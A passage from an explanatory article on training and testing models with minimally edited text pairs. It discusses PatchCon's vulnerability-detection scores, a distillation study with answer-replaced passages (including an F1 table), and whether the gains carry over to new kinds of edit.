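PatchCon has the highest pair score on the later vulnerabilities, but its net score is about half that of SCL-CVD or DELTA. The 95% interval for its net score runs from about −0.04 to 0.15, so we can't conclude from these pairs that it moves towards the right verdict more often than away from it. Training clearly made the model more likely to give the two versions different verdicts, but on new vulnerabilities it was much less reliable at identifying which version was flawed.

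Kehelella and Dutta trained small models to imitate larger ones. Half the training examples were originals and half were versions in which GPT-4o-mini had replaced the answer in the passage. They kept the total number of examples the same, so more data can't explain any gain. Their accuracy measure, F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Average F1 | T5, originals only | T5, with edited passages | Qwen2.5, originals only | Qwen2.5, with edited passages |
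|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from the training sources | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Tests from other sources | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Passages with replaced answers | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

The gains were smallest on tests from other sources. With only 16 training examples, Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower on those tests after training with edited passages (58.1) than without them (58.9). The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit. All the originals were examples on which the larger model was least certain of its answer, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such examples alone make poor training material. A baseline with randomly chosen originals might have been stronger.

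### Do the gains carry over to new kinds of edit?

Most of these experiments test a trained model on new examples of the same kind of edit it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues removed facts in both training and testing, and Kehelella and Dutta replaced answers in both. Even when the test passages came from new sources, the kind of edit stayed the same. The SNLI study's challenge examples come closer to testing other kinds of change, and on those examples, training on edited data sometimes hurt performance.

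Suppose a model trains on thousands of pairs like the ferry passage, in which only the bus's arrival time changes. It could learn to compare the two times and pass every new pair of this kind. But it might still fail if an editor left both times alone and added that the ferry leaves half an hour early on Sundays and that today is Sunday. A better test of what the model has learned would leave one kind of edit out of training, for example by training on changed times and testing on added exceptions.

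Training on pairs changes what a pair score means. If a model has never trained on such pairs, a high score is some evidence that it would handle other small changes to the text. After training, the same score may show only that the model handles the kind of edit it trained on. That can be enough if users will encounter only that kind, such as missing dates in a standard form. If they will encounter other kinds, the model's score on edits it didn't train on is more informative.

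Answer-preserving edits also become more important. A model that trains only on answer-changing pairs can learn to change its answer after any edit in the usual place, and more pairs of the same type will reward that habit. The control that moves the bus from 9:05 to 9:03 would reveal it. Including such edits in training should discourage the habit, but a fair test then needs answer-preserving edits of a kind the model hasn't seen.
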